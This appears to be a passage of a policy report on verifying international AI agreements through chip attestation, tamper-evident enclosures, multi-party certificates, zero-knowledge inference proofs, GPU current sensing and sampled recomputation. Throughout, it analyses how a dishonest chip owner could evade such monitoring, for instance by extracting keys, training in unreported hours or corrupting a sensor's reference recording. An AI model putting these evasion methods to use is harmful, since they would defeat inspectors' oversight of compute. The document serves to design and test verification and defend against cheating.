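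A sealed enclosure surrounds a server and shows whether anyone has opened it. A more active version erases its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues that would do this and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. Its designers concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security". O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attack, possibly by states, as an open challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that suitable server enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured.

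Repairs make enclosures harder to use. In the earlier example of a 12,500-server cluster, enclosures would have to be opened for repairs about 34 times a day. Each time, someone the inspecting party trusts would have to witness the opening, check the new parts and reseal the enclosure.

Revocation is the only one of these safeguards that is already part of ordinary attestation. It works only if the chipmaker learns that someone has extracted a key, and a hostile owner would keep this secret. The chipmaker could instead revoke every chip of a vulnerable model, but that would disqualify honest owners too.

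#### What new CPUs add

Intel's stronger memory mode stores a short check value with every 64-byte block and verifies it when the processor reads the block back. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The mode does not detect when a physical attacker replaces the current data in memory with older data.

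AMD's new EPYC 9006 processors have more extensive advertised protections, including "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" and Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust. Outsiders can read Caliptra's design, which would partly answer the objection that chipmakers keep their lowest layers secret, but they would still have to establish that the chip matches it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem and proposes that inspectors scan a chip's layout and compare it with the published design.

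StorageReview adds that the processors carry an "attestable manufacturing history". This could help inspectors spot a chip that took an unexpected route through the supply chain, but it would provide little evidence of whether the owner later tampered with the chip. AMD's short feature list also doesn't specify which physical attacks the mitigations stop, so an independent laboratory would need to test them before anyone relied on them in a treaty.

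### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing?

Tamper-proofing is meant to make an attack impossible, while tamper evidence is meant to ensure that an attack leaves a trace. Ansari favours tamper evidence as the standard for states, comparing it to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which are designed to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. For companies and smaller groups, Ansari thinks it is enough for cheating to cost more than complying.

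The main attraction is that the inspecting party doesn't have to build a box that defeats the best laboratory in the world. It only needs a reasonable chance of noticing, and that chance grows with every visit. Suppose the owner has altered ten of the 12,500 servers and inspectors open 300 at random each month. As calculated earlier, one visit has about a 22% chance of finding an altered server. Over a year:

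chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 95%

For a single altered server, the chance over a year is only about 25%. Both figures assume the alteration stays in place and inspectors recognise it.

The weak point is the assumption that the equipment used to copy a key stays in place. Someone who has copied a key can remove the equipment, reassemble the server and use the key elsewhere. The only evidence left would be a broken seal, and the owner can study seals for months and learn to replace them. A broken seal may also have an innocent explanation when technicians repair dozens of servers a day. The inspecting party would have to decide whether to accuse another government of cheating because of a broken seal.

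A more basic objection is that a trace may be found too late to stop the violation. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could reach the EU's threshold in about two days at best. Monthly visits would find the evidence long after the run had finished, and by then the owner could have copied the model to other machines. A late discovery might still justify a response or deter the next violation.

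The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A ban on training runs that take half a year leaves time for several inspections. A rule that every model must pass a test before release leaves very little time, because a forged result could reach the inspecting party within minutes of the test.

A sensible arrangement would therefore use both approaches. Seals and random visits could cover the large cluster, where violations take time. The few machines that produce decisive evidence, such as test results, could sit in a room that both sides guard. An enclosure that erases its keys when opened would be worth its cost for those machines, once someone builds one that withstands a serious attack.

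### Replacing keys that are part of the chip

Physical attacks expose one chip at a time, but a weakness in the signature scheme could expose all of them. If someone found a practical way to calculate a private key from the public key in a chip's certificate, an owner could forge reports for any chip without opening a server. Current AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve schemes, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break in this way. Ansari lists cryptographic weaknesses and quantum computing as threats to governance hardware.

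A website can respond to a weak signature scheme by creating a new key and obtaining a new certificate within minutes. For a chip, each step is harder:

1. The chip needs firmware that supports the new scheme. The manufacturer can update most firmware, but not the first code, which is part of the silicon. If that code recognises only signatures under the old scheme, it will also accept firmware with a forged one.
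2. The chip needs a new private key. Nobody can overwrite a key stored in fuses. Some chips derive their keys from a fused secret number, and new firmware could use the same number to derive a different kind of key.
3. The manufacturer has to certify the new public key, so it needs proof that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Normally the chip would prove this by signing with its old key. Once the old scheme is broken, a forger could provide the same proof.

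The change is therefore much easier to make before a scheme fails than afterwards. After a failure, the manufacturer could safely certify new keys only if it had recorded enough about each chip during manufacture to identify it later, or if the owner sent the chips back. A hostile owner might welcome this delay, during which an honest owner could not prove anything.

Chipmakers have begun to prepare for quantum computers. Intel (2026) describes its microcode authentication and memory encryption as quantum-ready in its platform security report. AMD lists post-quantum support for the EPYC 9006 series but adds "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme in which each key can sign only a limited number of messages. It therefore suits a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year, but is a poor fit for a chip that has to sign a new report whenever a verifier requests one.

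The new protection therefore probably covers the firmware but not the attestation reports. An inspecting party choosing hardware today should ask about each separately. It should also ask about the GPU, because a quantum-resistant CPU signature would not protect a GPU report signed with an older scheme.

Chips could sign every report under two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. Until they do, a public log can protect old evidence. If the inspecting party kept the root of the log's hash tree from 2026, a chip owner who learned to forge signatures in 2031 could not add a false report to the 2026 records, because the root depends on the hash function, not the signatures. The log would not make new reports trustworthy, but both sides could still rely on those recorded before the scheme failed.

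## Would a rival state accept the chipmaker's signature?

Every attestation in the demonstrations relies on a key certified by an American company, and the US government might order that company to cheat and keep the order secret. Seals, guards and stronger signature schemes wouldn't protect an inspecting party from this, because they protect a chip's key from the chip's owner rather than from the company that made the key. A state negotiating an AI treaty with the United States would have to consider this risk, even though most cloud customers can ignore it.

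### What the chipmaker controls

Nvidia plays a part in every step of the attestation procedure that Gu and colleagues traced.

| Step | Nvidia's role | Can an outsider replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the key | Burns a private key into each GPU | No |
| Certifying the key | Signs the certificates, up to its own root | Not yet. Others could add a second certificate, but the specification for this is a draft |
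| Firmware | Writes and signs it, and keeps the source secret | No. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed |
| Reference values | Publishes and signs them | In part. An outsider can accept only a short list of versions, but can't read the firmware behind them |
| Revocation | Runs the service | In part. An outsider can reject more chips than Nvidia does, but depends on Nvidia for news of stolen keys |
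| Checking the report | Runs the service | Yes, with a local verifier |

The sample code in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lets users set the addresses of the reference-value and revocation services, so a state could point it to stored copies of Nvidia's files. Nvidia offers a product called Trust Outpost for keeping such copies at sites without an internet connection, but customers need an agreement with the company to use it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

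Stored copies also let the state avoid telling Nvidia which chips it is checking. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each query to the revocation service identifies a certificate, so a verifier that queries Nvidia directly reveals the chip. The licence terms (Nvidia, 2026) also allow Nvidia to collect the customer's IP address and the GPU's "device unique identity key pair". This probably means only the public key, since the private key is not supposed to leave the chip, but a rival state would want an explanation.

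Facilities outside Nvidia's headquarters may also be able to certify keys. Nvidia describes a separate certifying authority for each facility that manufactures its switch trays, a type of networking equipment. Gu and colleagues found a "provisioner" certificate directly above the H100's own in the certificate chain. If Nvidia organises GPU certificates in the same way as those for switch trays, an inspecting party has to trust every such facility.

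### What each side might fear

Suppose China inspects an American company that uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia could certify a false key and use it to sign reports about training runs that never happened. China could take apart every GPU in the data centre without finding anything wrong, because the false key was never in a chip.

If the United States inspects a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips, Nvidia has little reason to forge evidence for the company. But Nvidia could withdraw the chips' certificates or stop publishing reference values for their firmware, and an honest company could then no longer prove anything through attestation. A treaty could let both sides keep using the certificate and firmware files as they stood on an agreed date unless both accept a change. But a stolen key would then also stay valid until both sides agreed to reject it. The company might also fear that the chips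 contain hidden functions for spying or remote shutdown.

All attestation depends on the assumption that the chipmaker and the chip owner won't collude. This assumption is weakest when a country uses chips from its own manufacturer, because the chipmaker and the owner then answer to the same government.

### The 2025 dispute over the H20

China's fear of hidden functions became public on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a Hopper chip. The US government had barred Nvidia from selling the H20 to China in April, then allowed sales again about two weeks before the summons. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

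According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator based its concern on US experts, who it said had revealed that tracking and remote-shutdown technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* adds that the regulator also pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location tracking in export-restricted AI chips. The bill shows that some US lawmakers want tracking, but it is not evidence that existing chips have it.

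Nvidia immediately denied the allegation, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control, CTV News reported. Within a week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which appeared in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber argues that such features would help hackers and undermine trust in US technology. His example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it.

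Neither side published evidence that could settle the matter. The regulator did not identify a circuit or code, and Nvidia's repeated denials are not proof when the hardware is closed. Suspicion can persist because outsiders still don't know, for example, what some of the H100's readable registers do.

An owner can limit the danger from hidden functions by disconnecting the machines from the internet. A tracker then couldn't report its location, and no shutdown command could arrive from outside, though a timer built into the firmware could still stop the chip. Disconnection doesn't prevent false certificates, which are the greater problem for a treaty. Reber's objection to single points of failure also applies to Nvidia's root key, since anyone who controlled it could certify false keys for any model of GPU.

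### What is known about Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States would face the same question if it inspected a data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei calls these NPUs, or neural processing units. In a white paper, Huawei (2025) describes features similar to Nvidia's:

- a root of trust built into each NPU, with secure boot
- DICE, a standard method of deriving identity keys from a built-in secret and measurements of the firmware
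- an enclave that keeps the host's operating system and administrators out of the NPU's private memory
- remote attestation, with a report on the NPU's identity and security status

The NPU works with Huawei's Kunpeng CPU, which uses the Arm architecture. Arm has designed hardware support for confidential virtual machines, but Huawei notes that existing Arm servers don't fully support this design. Huawei therefore built a substitute, virtCCA, on an older Arm security feature. Huawei's *Change Description*, a release note, lists support for connecting one of these virtual machines to a single 310P, an NPU model. Huawei's documentation for the newer Kunpeng 950 describes confidential virtual machines with remote attestation that follow Arm's own design.

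Huawei says that several pieces of its start-up and management firmware are certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate product security. But in its account of Ascend attestation, Huawei does not explain who certifies an NPU's key, who publishes the reference values or how a customer learns that Huawei has withdrawn a certificate. There also appears to be no public study of Huawei's NPU enclave comparable to Gu and colleagues' work on the H100. An American inspector of Huawei chips would therefore start with less information than a Chinese inspector of Nvidia chips.

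Huawei plans a "distributed" root of trust for its cloud, which would store keys and measurements in several places so that one failure would not compromise a whole cluster. This would help against intruders, but it would not reassure a rival state if Huawei controlled all of those places.

### Ways to avoid relying on one company

| Proposal | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Open designs for the root of trust | Product. AMD's EPYC 9006 processors contain Caliptra |
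| Joint inspection of randomly chosen chips | On paper. Matching a chip to its design is an open research problem |
| Certificates from several parties | Draft specification |
| Separate verification processor | Prototype under construction in 2024, without all the planned security features |
| Network taps that both sides examine | On paper |

#### Open designs

OpenTitan is another open design for a root of trust, like Caliptra. Either side can read both designs and look for back doors.

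Caliptra also offers some protection against a manufacturer that secretly keeps a copy of each chip's built-in secret. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes how the chip can derive an additional identity key from two secrets:

additional key = derive(factory secret, field secret)

The manufacturer sets the factory secret, and the buyer can program the field secret into fuses after delivery. A manufacturer that knows only the factory secret can't calculate the additional key. Under a treaty, the inspecting party would have to choose the field secret, because otherwise an owner working with the manufacturer would know both secrets.

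This protection depends on the finished chip following the published design. It also covers only the root of trust, so an AI chip with an open root of trust could still have a hidden function elsewhere.

#### Joint inspection

The two sides could check the finished chips by picking some at random from a delivery and having a laboratory photograph their circuits layer by layer, which destroys the sampled chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests random inspections as one way to monitor a supply chain but does not work out the details.

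A hidden function could be very small. Ansari describes a proposed licensing circuit that needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100.

Sampling works best against a back door in every chip, because any chip the laboratory examines would contain it. A manufacturer that altered only a few chips would be much harder to catch. If 100 chips in a delivery of 100,000 had a hidden circuit, then:

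chance that 300 random chips include one ≈ 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Inspection would also do nothing to detect a certificate for a key that isn't in any chip.

#### Certificates from several parties

A second certificate could address that problem. Businesses have a similar interest in depending less on one vendor. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, asks whether users of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP could partly separate the root of trust from the CPU maker. The Open Compute Project's draft, which credits contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom, describes a method that works roughly as follows:

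1. The chip arrives with an identity key that the manufacturer has certified.
2. A second party sends the chip a nonce and asks it to sign a statement containing the public key to be certified.
3. The second party checks the manufacturer's certificates and any other evidence it has that the chip is genuine.
4. It issues its own certificate, which the chip can store next to the manufacturer's.
5. A verifier can later request a report that leads to the second party's root key.

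The draft is designed for data-centre operators and their tenants, but rival states could use the same steps. Suppose China certified the key of each GPU in an American data centre when the owner installed it, and accepted only reports signed with those keys. If Nvidia later created a key for a GPU that didn't exist, China would reject its reports because it had never certified that key.

The second party can also tie its certificate to particular firmware by certifying a key that the chip derives partly from a measurement of that firmware. If the firmware changes, the chip derives a different key, which the certificate doesn't cover. The manufacturer therefore couldn't quietly install new versions of that firmware.

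The second party still has to trust the manufacturer when it issues the certificate. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the certified key could use it to forge reports, unless the key also depended on a field secret that the manufacturer didn't know. China would also need to control the equipment used in step 2 to ensure that the answer came from the chip rather than a hidden computer. The unfinished draft leaves out revocation, and its section on confidential computing is still empty.

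#### Hardware that both sides build or examine

Petrie and colleagues propose a design in which both sides would have to trust a separate, open-source secure processor instead of the AI chip. This processor would sit inside the sealed enclosure described earlier and handle all data entering and leaving the chip, which both sides could treat as a sealed component. The processor could sign the evidence itself and block any hidden function in the chip from sending data out.

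The secure processor would accept new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it. If two states both had to sign, neither could install a harmful version alone. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should stop working unless updated about every three months, so either state could disable them by refusing to sign. To prevent this, they propose letting chips return to a permanently approved version with basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

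In 2024 a related project was building a proof of concept from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues said the proof of concept would not meet all their security requirements. They expected development to take several years and were unsure how secure the result could be. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much passing all of an AI chip's data through another processor would reduce performance.

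Network taps could be easier to add to existing clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes taps that both sides have examined, which would record the data passing between AI chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Someone still has to design or find suitable taps and show that the recorded traffic is enough to rule out undeclared work. A tap on a Blackwell server's encrypted NVLink connections would also need the keys, or the data it recorded would be unreadable.

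A separate device also needs a manufacturer that both sides trust. Finding one may be easier than for an AI chip, because a simple processor doesn't need the most advanced factories. The states could also each build a device and connect the two in series, so that either device could reject the evidence. Both devices would then handle the chip owner's weights and data, so the owner would have to make sure the rival's device could not leak them.

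## What can valid attestations not show?

Even if the two sides have solved the problem of trusting the chipmaker and every signature is sound, the inspecting party learns only that particular chips loaded particular software at particular times. A chip owner could still break an agreement by using chips it never declared, by running forbidden workloads during hours that no report covers, or by using an approved program for a forbidden purpose.

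### Undeclared chips

An attestation report describes only the chip that signed it. If a company declares 100,000 GPUs and all of them pass attestation, it may still own another 20,000 in a second building, and the reports would look the same whether or not it did. Random checks of the declared servers wouldn't find the extra GPUs. A network key reserved for attested servers would keep them out of the declared cluster, but the owner could still connect them to one another.

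The inspecting party could compare the device numbers in the attestation reports with the chipmaker's delivery records and ask about any chips missing from the reports. This comparison would miss smuggled chips and chips from a manufacturer that keeps false records.

### Hours without a report

A GPU usually attests once, when it starts. An owner could run approved software all day, reset the GPUs into normal mode at midnight, train a forbidden model until four in the morning, and then restart the approved software. The next report would be valid and would not show the training. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 GPUs working full time could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two days. At four hours a night, they would need about 13 days.

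To close this gap, the inspecting party has to account for all of the chips' time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus the model or the code and data it used. The company would then publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

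Attestation could make such a log harder to falsify, because approved software could sign the entries as it ran. Idle time is harder to verify, since a GPU that is switched off can't sign anything. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, idle chips, including spares, downtime and racks not yet in use, make up 7% of the total.

Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies have strong reasons to cheat. If this means that 6% of the computing power could be mislabelled, a company with 100,000 GPUs could hide the work of 6,000, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks. Accounting this accurate could show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, but not that it had avoided a single forbidden training run of that size.

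### Approved programs and forbidden uses

A valid attestation can show that a server runs approved weights and code, but not what they are used for. The same model can answer a chemistry student's question or help plan a cyberattack, and the hashes are correct in both cases. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for checking agreements between rival states, treats an owner secretly running permitted models for prohibited purposes as the hardest violation to detect.

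The approved software could include a monitor that blocks certain uses, but the individual requests in many forbidden projects look innocent. A permitted model could also write training examples for a forbidden one. Dean and Larsen's log includes a field for whether a conversation feeds into training, but the company fills in that field.

The agreed rule may miss the danger, and a weight hash can't show whether it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if inspectors can verify that a model stayed under a computation limit or scored below a certain level on a test, someone still has to establish that the limit or test addresses the risk.

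### Where certificates fit among six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four goals, which cover both declared and undeclared uses of large numbers of AI chips. Signed certificates about workloads are much more useful for verifying the declared uses.

| Goal | What certificates can contribute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | Signed records linking code, data, weights and outputs | No public demonstration on a large training cluster |
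| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Proof that an agreed test ran and gave a certain result | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The owner has accounted for all use of known data centres | Signed entries for the hours when approved software ran | Hours without entries, and forbidden uses of approved software |
| There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Almost nothing | Nearly the whole question |

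The paper then proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features in the AI chips, including confidential computing
2. network taps on the links between chips
3. analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with recomputation of some of the work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Certificates belong to the first layer. The paper says that this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that its security challenges are severe, partly because a state may not trust the chip's supplier. The second and third layers use separate devices, which inspectors could add to existing data centres.

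The last three can uncover a building that no one has listed. For example, an electrician who wired a secret data centre could report it without understanding attestation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The paper adds satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

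The paper argues that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's failures. Today's certificates are far from a complete first layer. According to the paper, cheaters could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Three checks that rely less on the chip

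Three other kinds of evidence do not require inspectors to trust an AI chip's signature. The mathematical proofs mentioned earlier, which Anthropic has prototyped in FlashProve, show that a particular model gave a particular answer. A sensor on a GPU's power supply can reveal what kind of work the GPU is doing. Inspectors can also repeat a random sample of the work on machines they trust.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | What the inspecting party has to trust |
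|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | A committed model produced a given answer | About 72 times ordinary inference per GPU | The mathematics and the program that checks proofs |
| Supply-current sensing | A GPU did not train while the sensor was watching | One sensor per GPU, with no extra work for the GPU | The sensor, its installation and the reference recording |
| Sampled recomputation | Recorded work matches the owner's account of it | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | Guards, network taps and its own simple checking devices |

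#### Proving an answer mathematically

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation or learning anything about the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

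Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures for a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token:

1. The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The client downloads the resulting 6.5-megabyte commitment.
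2. For each answer, the prover repeats the model's calculation in a form suited to proofs. On one H100 it handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes.
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

Compared with ordinary inference on eight H100s, the overhead was about 72x per GPU across the runs and about 94x at the heaviest load. Proving every answer would therefore take far too much compute for a large service.

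A provider could instead commit to all its answers and prove a random sample chosen afterwards by the inspecting party. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the cost of inference. If the service gave a million answers, 3,000 of them from a forbidden model, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The inspecting party still has to trust the checking software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them. The prover has no such formal check. An error in the prover couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it might leak the weights.

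Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial servers use rounded decimal arithmetic. The two versions can give different answers on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove the answer it gave. An inspector would have to decide how many such failures to excuse, and a dishonest provider could hide substitutions among them.

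Song's own system checks random pieces of the calculation the server actually performed. Its overhead is lower partly because it tolerates more cheating. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would multiply a proof's overhead by about 6.6. Song has proved full answers only for much smaller models, and one such proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also look for proofs with less overhead because they consider the usual amount prohibitive.

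Some of the difficulty comes from hiding the weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a related system whose proofs do not hide them. About 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

All these proofs concern the answer, not the hardware, so they would be equally valid if the provider had produced the answer on an undeclared chip. They also contain no information about the provider's other work. Attestation could link the answer to a particular machine. Because attestation adds little overhead, the provider could attest every answer and prove only a sample, so that someone with a stolen chip key would still risk being caught.

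#### Measuring a GPU's electric current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to observe a GPU without relying on its software. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable and measures changes in the current, to record 23.4 hours of data while GPU workloads alternated between idling, training and inference.

A statistical model learned the patterns of permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, disguised or not.

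In a second test, the operator tried to hide training by alternating it with declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but an inspecting party would need a way to filter out false alarms. It could look for alarms on many GPUs at once, since a large training run would affect thousands simultaneously.

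The method depends on an honest reference recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training and raise no alarms on permitted work, which gives the inspecting party no reason to suspect a problem.

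The inspecting party could make the recording while attested software ran an agreed set of inference tasks. The sensor could then monitor the GPU between attestation reports. If the inspecting party did not trust the GPU's attestation, it could instead make the recording on the same type of GPU in a room that both sides guarded.

The sensor distinguishes kinds of work, not individual models, so a forbidden model answering questions would probably look much like a permitted one. The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than the experiment suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then trains on the ones that score well. Dean and Larsen count generating those answers as internal inference, so a current monitor might accept a large part of such a training run as permitted work.

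#### Repeating a random sample

The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not need a chip that both states trust:

1. Simple network taps copy and hash the traffic on the data centre's cables. The inspecting party receives only signed hashes, while the owner stores the data.
2. The inspecting party later picks random stretches of time. The owner has to put the matching data into a secure evaluation room with no outside connection.
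3. Machines in the room compare the data with the earlier hashes and repeat the work. They release only an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as whether a permitted model produced the recorded outputs.

Each state builds its own small devices for hashing, comparing results and controlling what leaves the room. The devices check one another, so one state's altered device would produce a mismatch. Guards, cameras and random inspections ensure that nobody rewires the taps. The taps record traffic whether or not the owner has declared it, so they can reveal work that no attested program logged.

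Repeating the work requires the weights, the prompts and the random numbers that the server used to choose each word. Song notes that existing methods, such as TOPLOC and DiFR, are therefore unsuitable for ordinary customers of a secret model. A guarded room avoids this problem because machines there can use all three without showing them to the inspectors.

The draft aims for a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. Repeating 1% of the work would need a second cluster about 1% as large, plus the taps and storage. These are targets, and existing prototypes seem to fall well short of what a treaty would need. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that checks on inference would substantially slow hidden training only if they met at least one of three conditions:

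- The owner proves that declared work used more than 95% of the computation, leaving little for anything else.
- The machines erase their memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run.
- Recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the outputs' capacity free to carry hidden data. If this refers to the amount of data, a gigabyte of output could conceal at most 100 kilobytes.

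Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

A mismatch can come from a stray bit flip or a software bug as well as from cheating, so a cheater could blame a bug. The draft therefore suggests that the two sides test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Attestation could show investigators which software version the machine had loaded, and could help the room's machines reproduce the original conditions exactly. If a chip's report and the repeated calculation disagreed, the inspecting party would know that at least one of them was faulty.

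### Inference first, or training too?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to make inference or training verifiable first. Lui (2026) defines both options in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips only run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on operations. It is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

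*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released on 9 July (Larsen, 2026), proposes starting with inference and adding verified training later, according to Lui. Lui sees growing support for this order and warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference alone, but does not call that work useless.

The case for starting with inference is partly economic. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that with today's tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres switch back on. Inference is also easier to check than a training run, which lasts for months and keeps changing the weights. Inspectors can repeat one answer in seconds and compare it with a short list of permitted models.

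The main weakness of this approach is that it makes a complete ban on training the easiest rule to verify. Governments might refuse a ban but accept a limit, which they could not verify without tools for checking training. A ban would also stop companies from training safer models or correcting faults in old ones. Existing law is another reason to develop these tools, since the EU's threshold concerns the computation used in training. Cryptographers have also started developing proofs for training, in work such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

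It makes sense for engineers to start with inference, because checking training would also require the taps, hashes and guarded rooms. Starting there in negotiations is riskier, because tools that can only confirm "no training" would have to detect almost all hidden training to be useful, and the three conditions above suggest that this is difficult.

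## Do demonstrations with cooperative operators count as evidence for treaty verification?

In every governance demonstration so far, whoever ran the hardware wanted the check to succeed. Under a treaty, the chip owner might want to cheat undetected. How much these cooperative demonstrations count as evidence depends on whether they are used to show that a scheme works, that it is affordable, that the parties will accept it, or that it resists attack.

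### What a willing operator can teach

Some faults appear only when people build and run the whole system. The 2024 pilot showed that participants needed a way to redact code, and the Gemini pilots showed that Google's proprietary components did not fit the allow-list method.

Pilots also test whether organisations will take part, which laboratory attacks on chips cannot do. Trask and colleagues write that their method's success depends on whether organisations are confident enough in it to entrust it with proprietary assets. Google agreed to do so.

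A pilot gives staff experience and produces software and first estimates of time and cost. Companies may pay for some of this work themselves. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, calls proof of which model version is running a promising testing ground. Current methods seem able to provide this proof, and developers have their own reason to want it, since it would help them detect tampering by insiders.

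An opposing team also needs something to attack. Until someone has built a complete scheme, testers can only look for weaknesses in its parts.

### Why success says little about security

A scheme is secure against a server's owner only if the owner's best attack fails. A cooperative operator runs the approved software and doesn't open the server, so it never looks for that attack. However many of these runs succeed, they show only that the scheme works when the operator doesn't try to defeat it.

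Ansari gives an example from another kind of monitoring, in which classifiers that use signals such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That accuracy is achievable in cooperative cloud environments, but as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on disguised workloads. A cloud company could use the 95% figure to plan its own monitoring, but an inspector facing a dishonest owner could not rely on it.

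The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary is similarly cautious about attestation. It says that methods are probably not enough on their own against a state if they rely mainly on reports from trusted hardware inside that state's own data centre.

A successful pilot could even do harm. Ansari warns that policies that ignore adversaries may create a false sense of security and delay stronger methods. A government that took the Gemini pilots as proof that verification works against a hostile owner might stop funding the work needed to prove it.

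### A toy calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the dispute more exact. The numbers in this toy calculation are invented. Suppose an inspecting party starts with a 30% belief that a scheme resists a hostile owner, and then sees the scheme pass a test:

belief after a pass = (0.3 × R) ÷ (0.3 × R + 0.7 × W)

Here R is the chance that a resistant scheme passes, and W is the chance that a weak one passes.

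In a cooperative demonstration nobody attacks the scheme, so its weaknesses don't affect the result. If both kinds of scheme pass 90% of the time:

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) = 30%

The belief has not moved. In an adversarial test, suppose a resistant scheme always survives and a weak one survives 20% of the time:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 68%

If the scheme failed that test, the belief would drop to zero.

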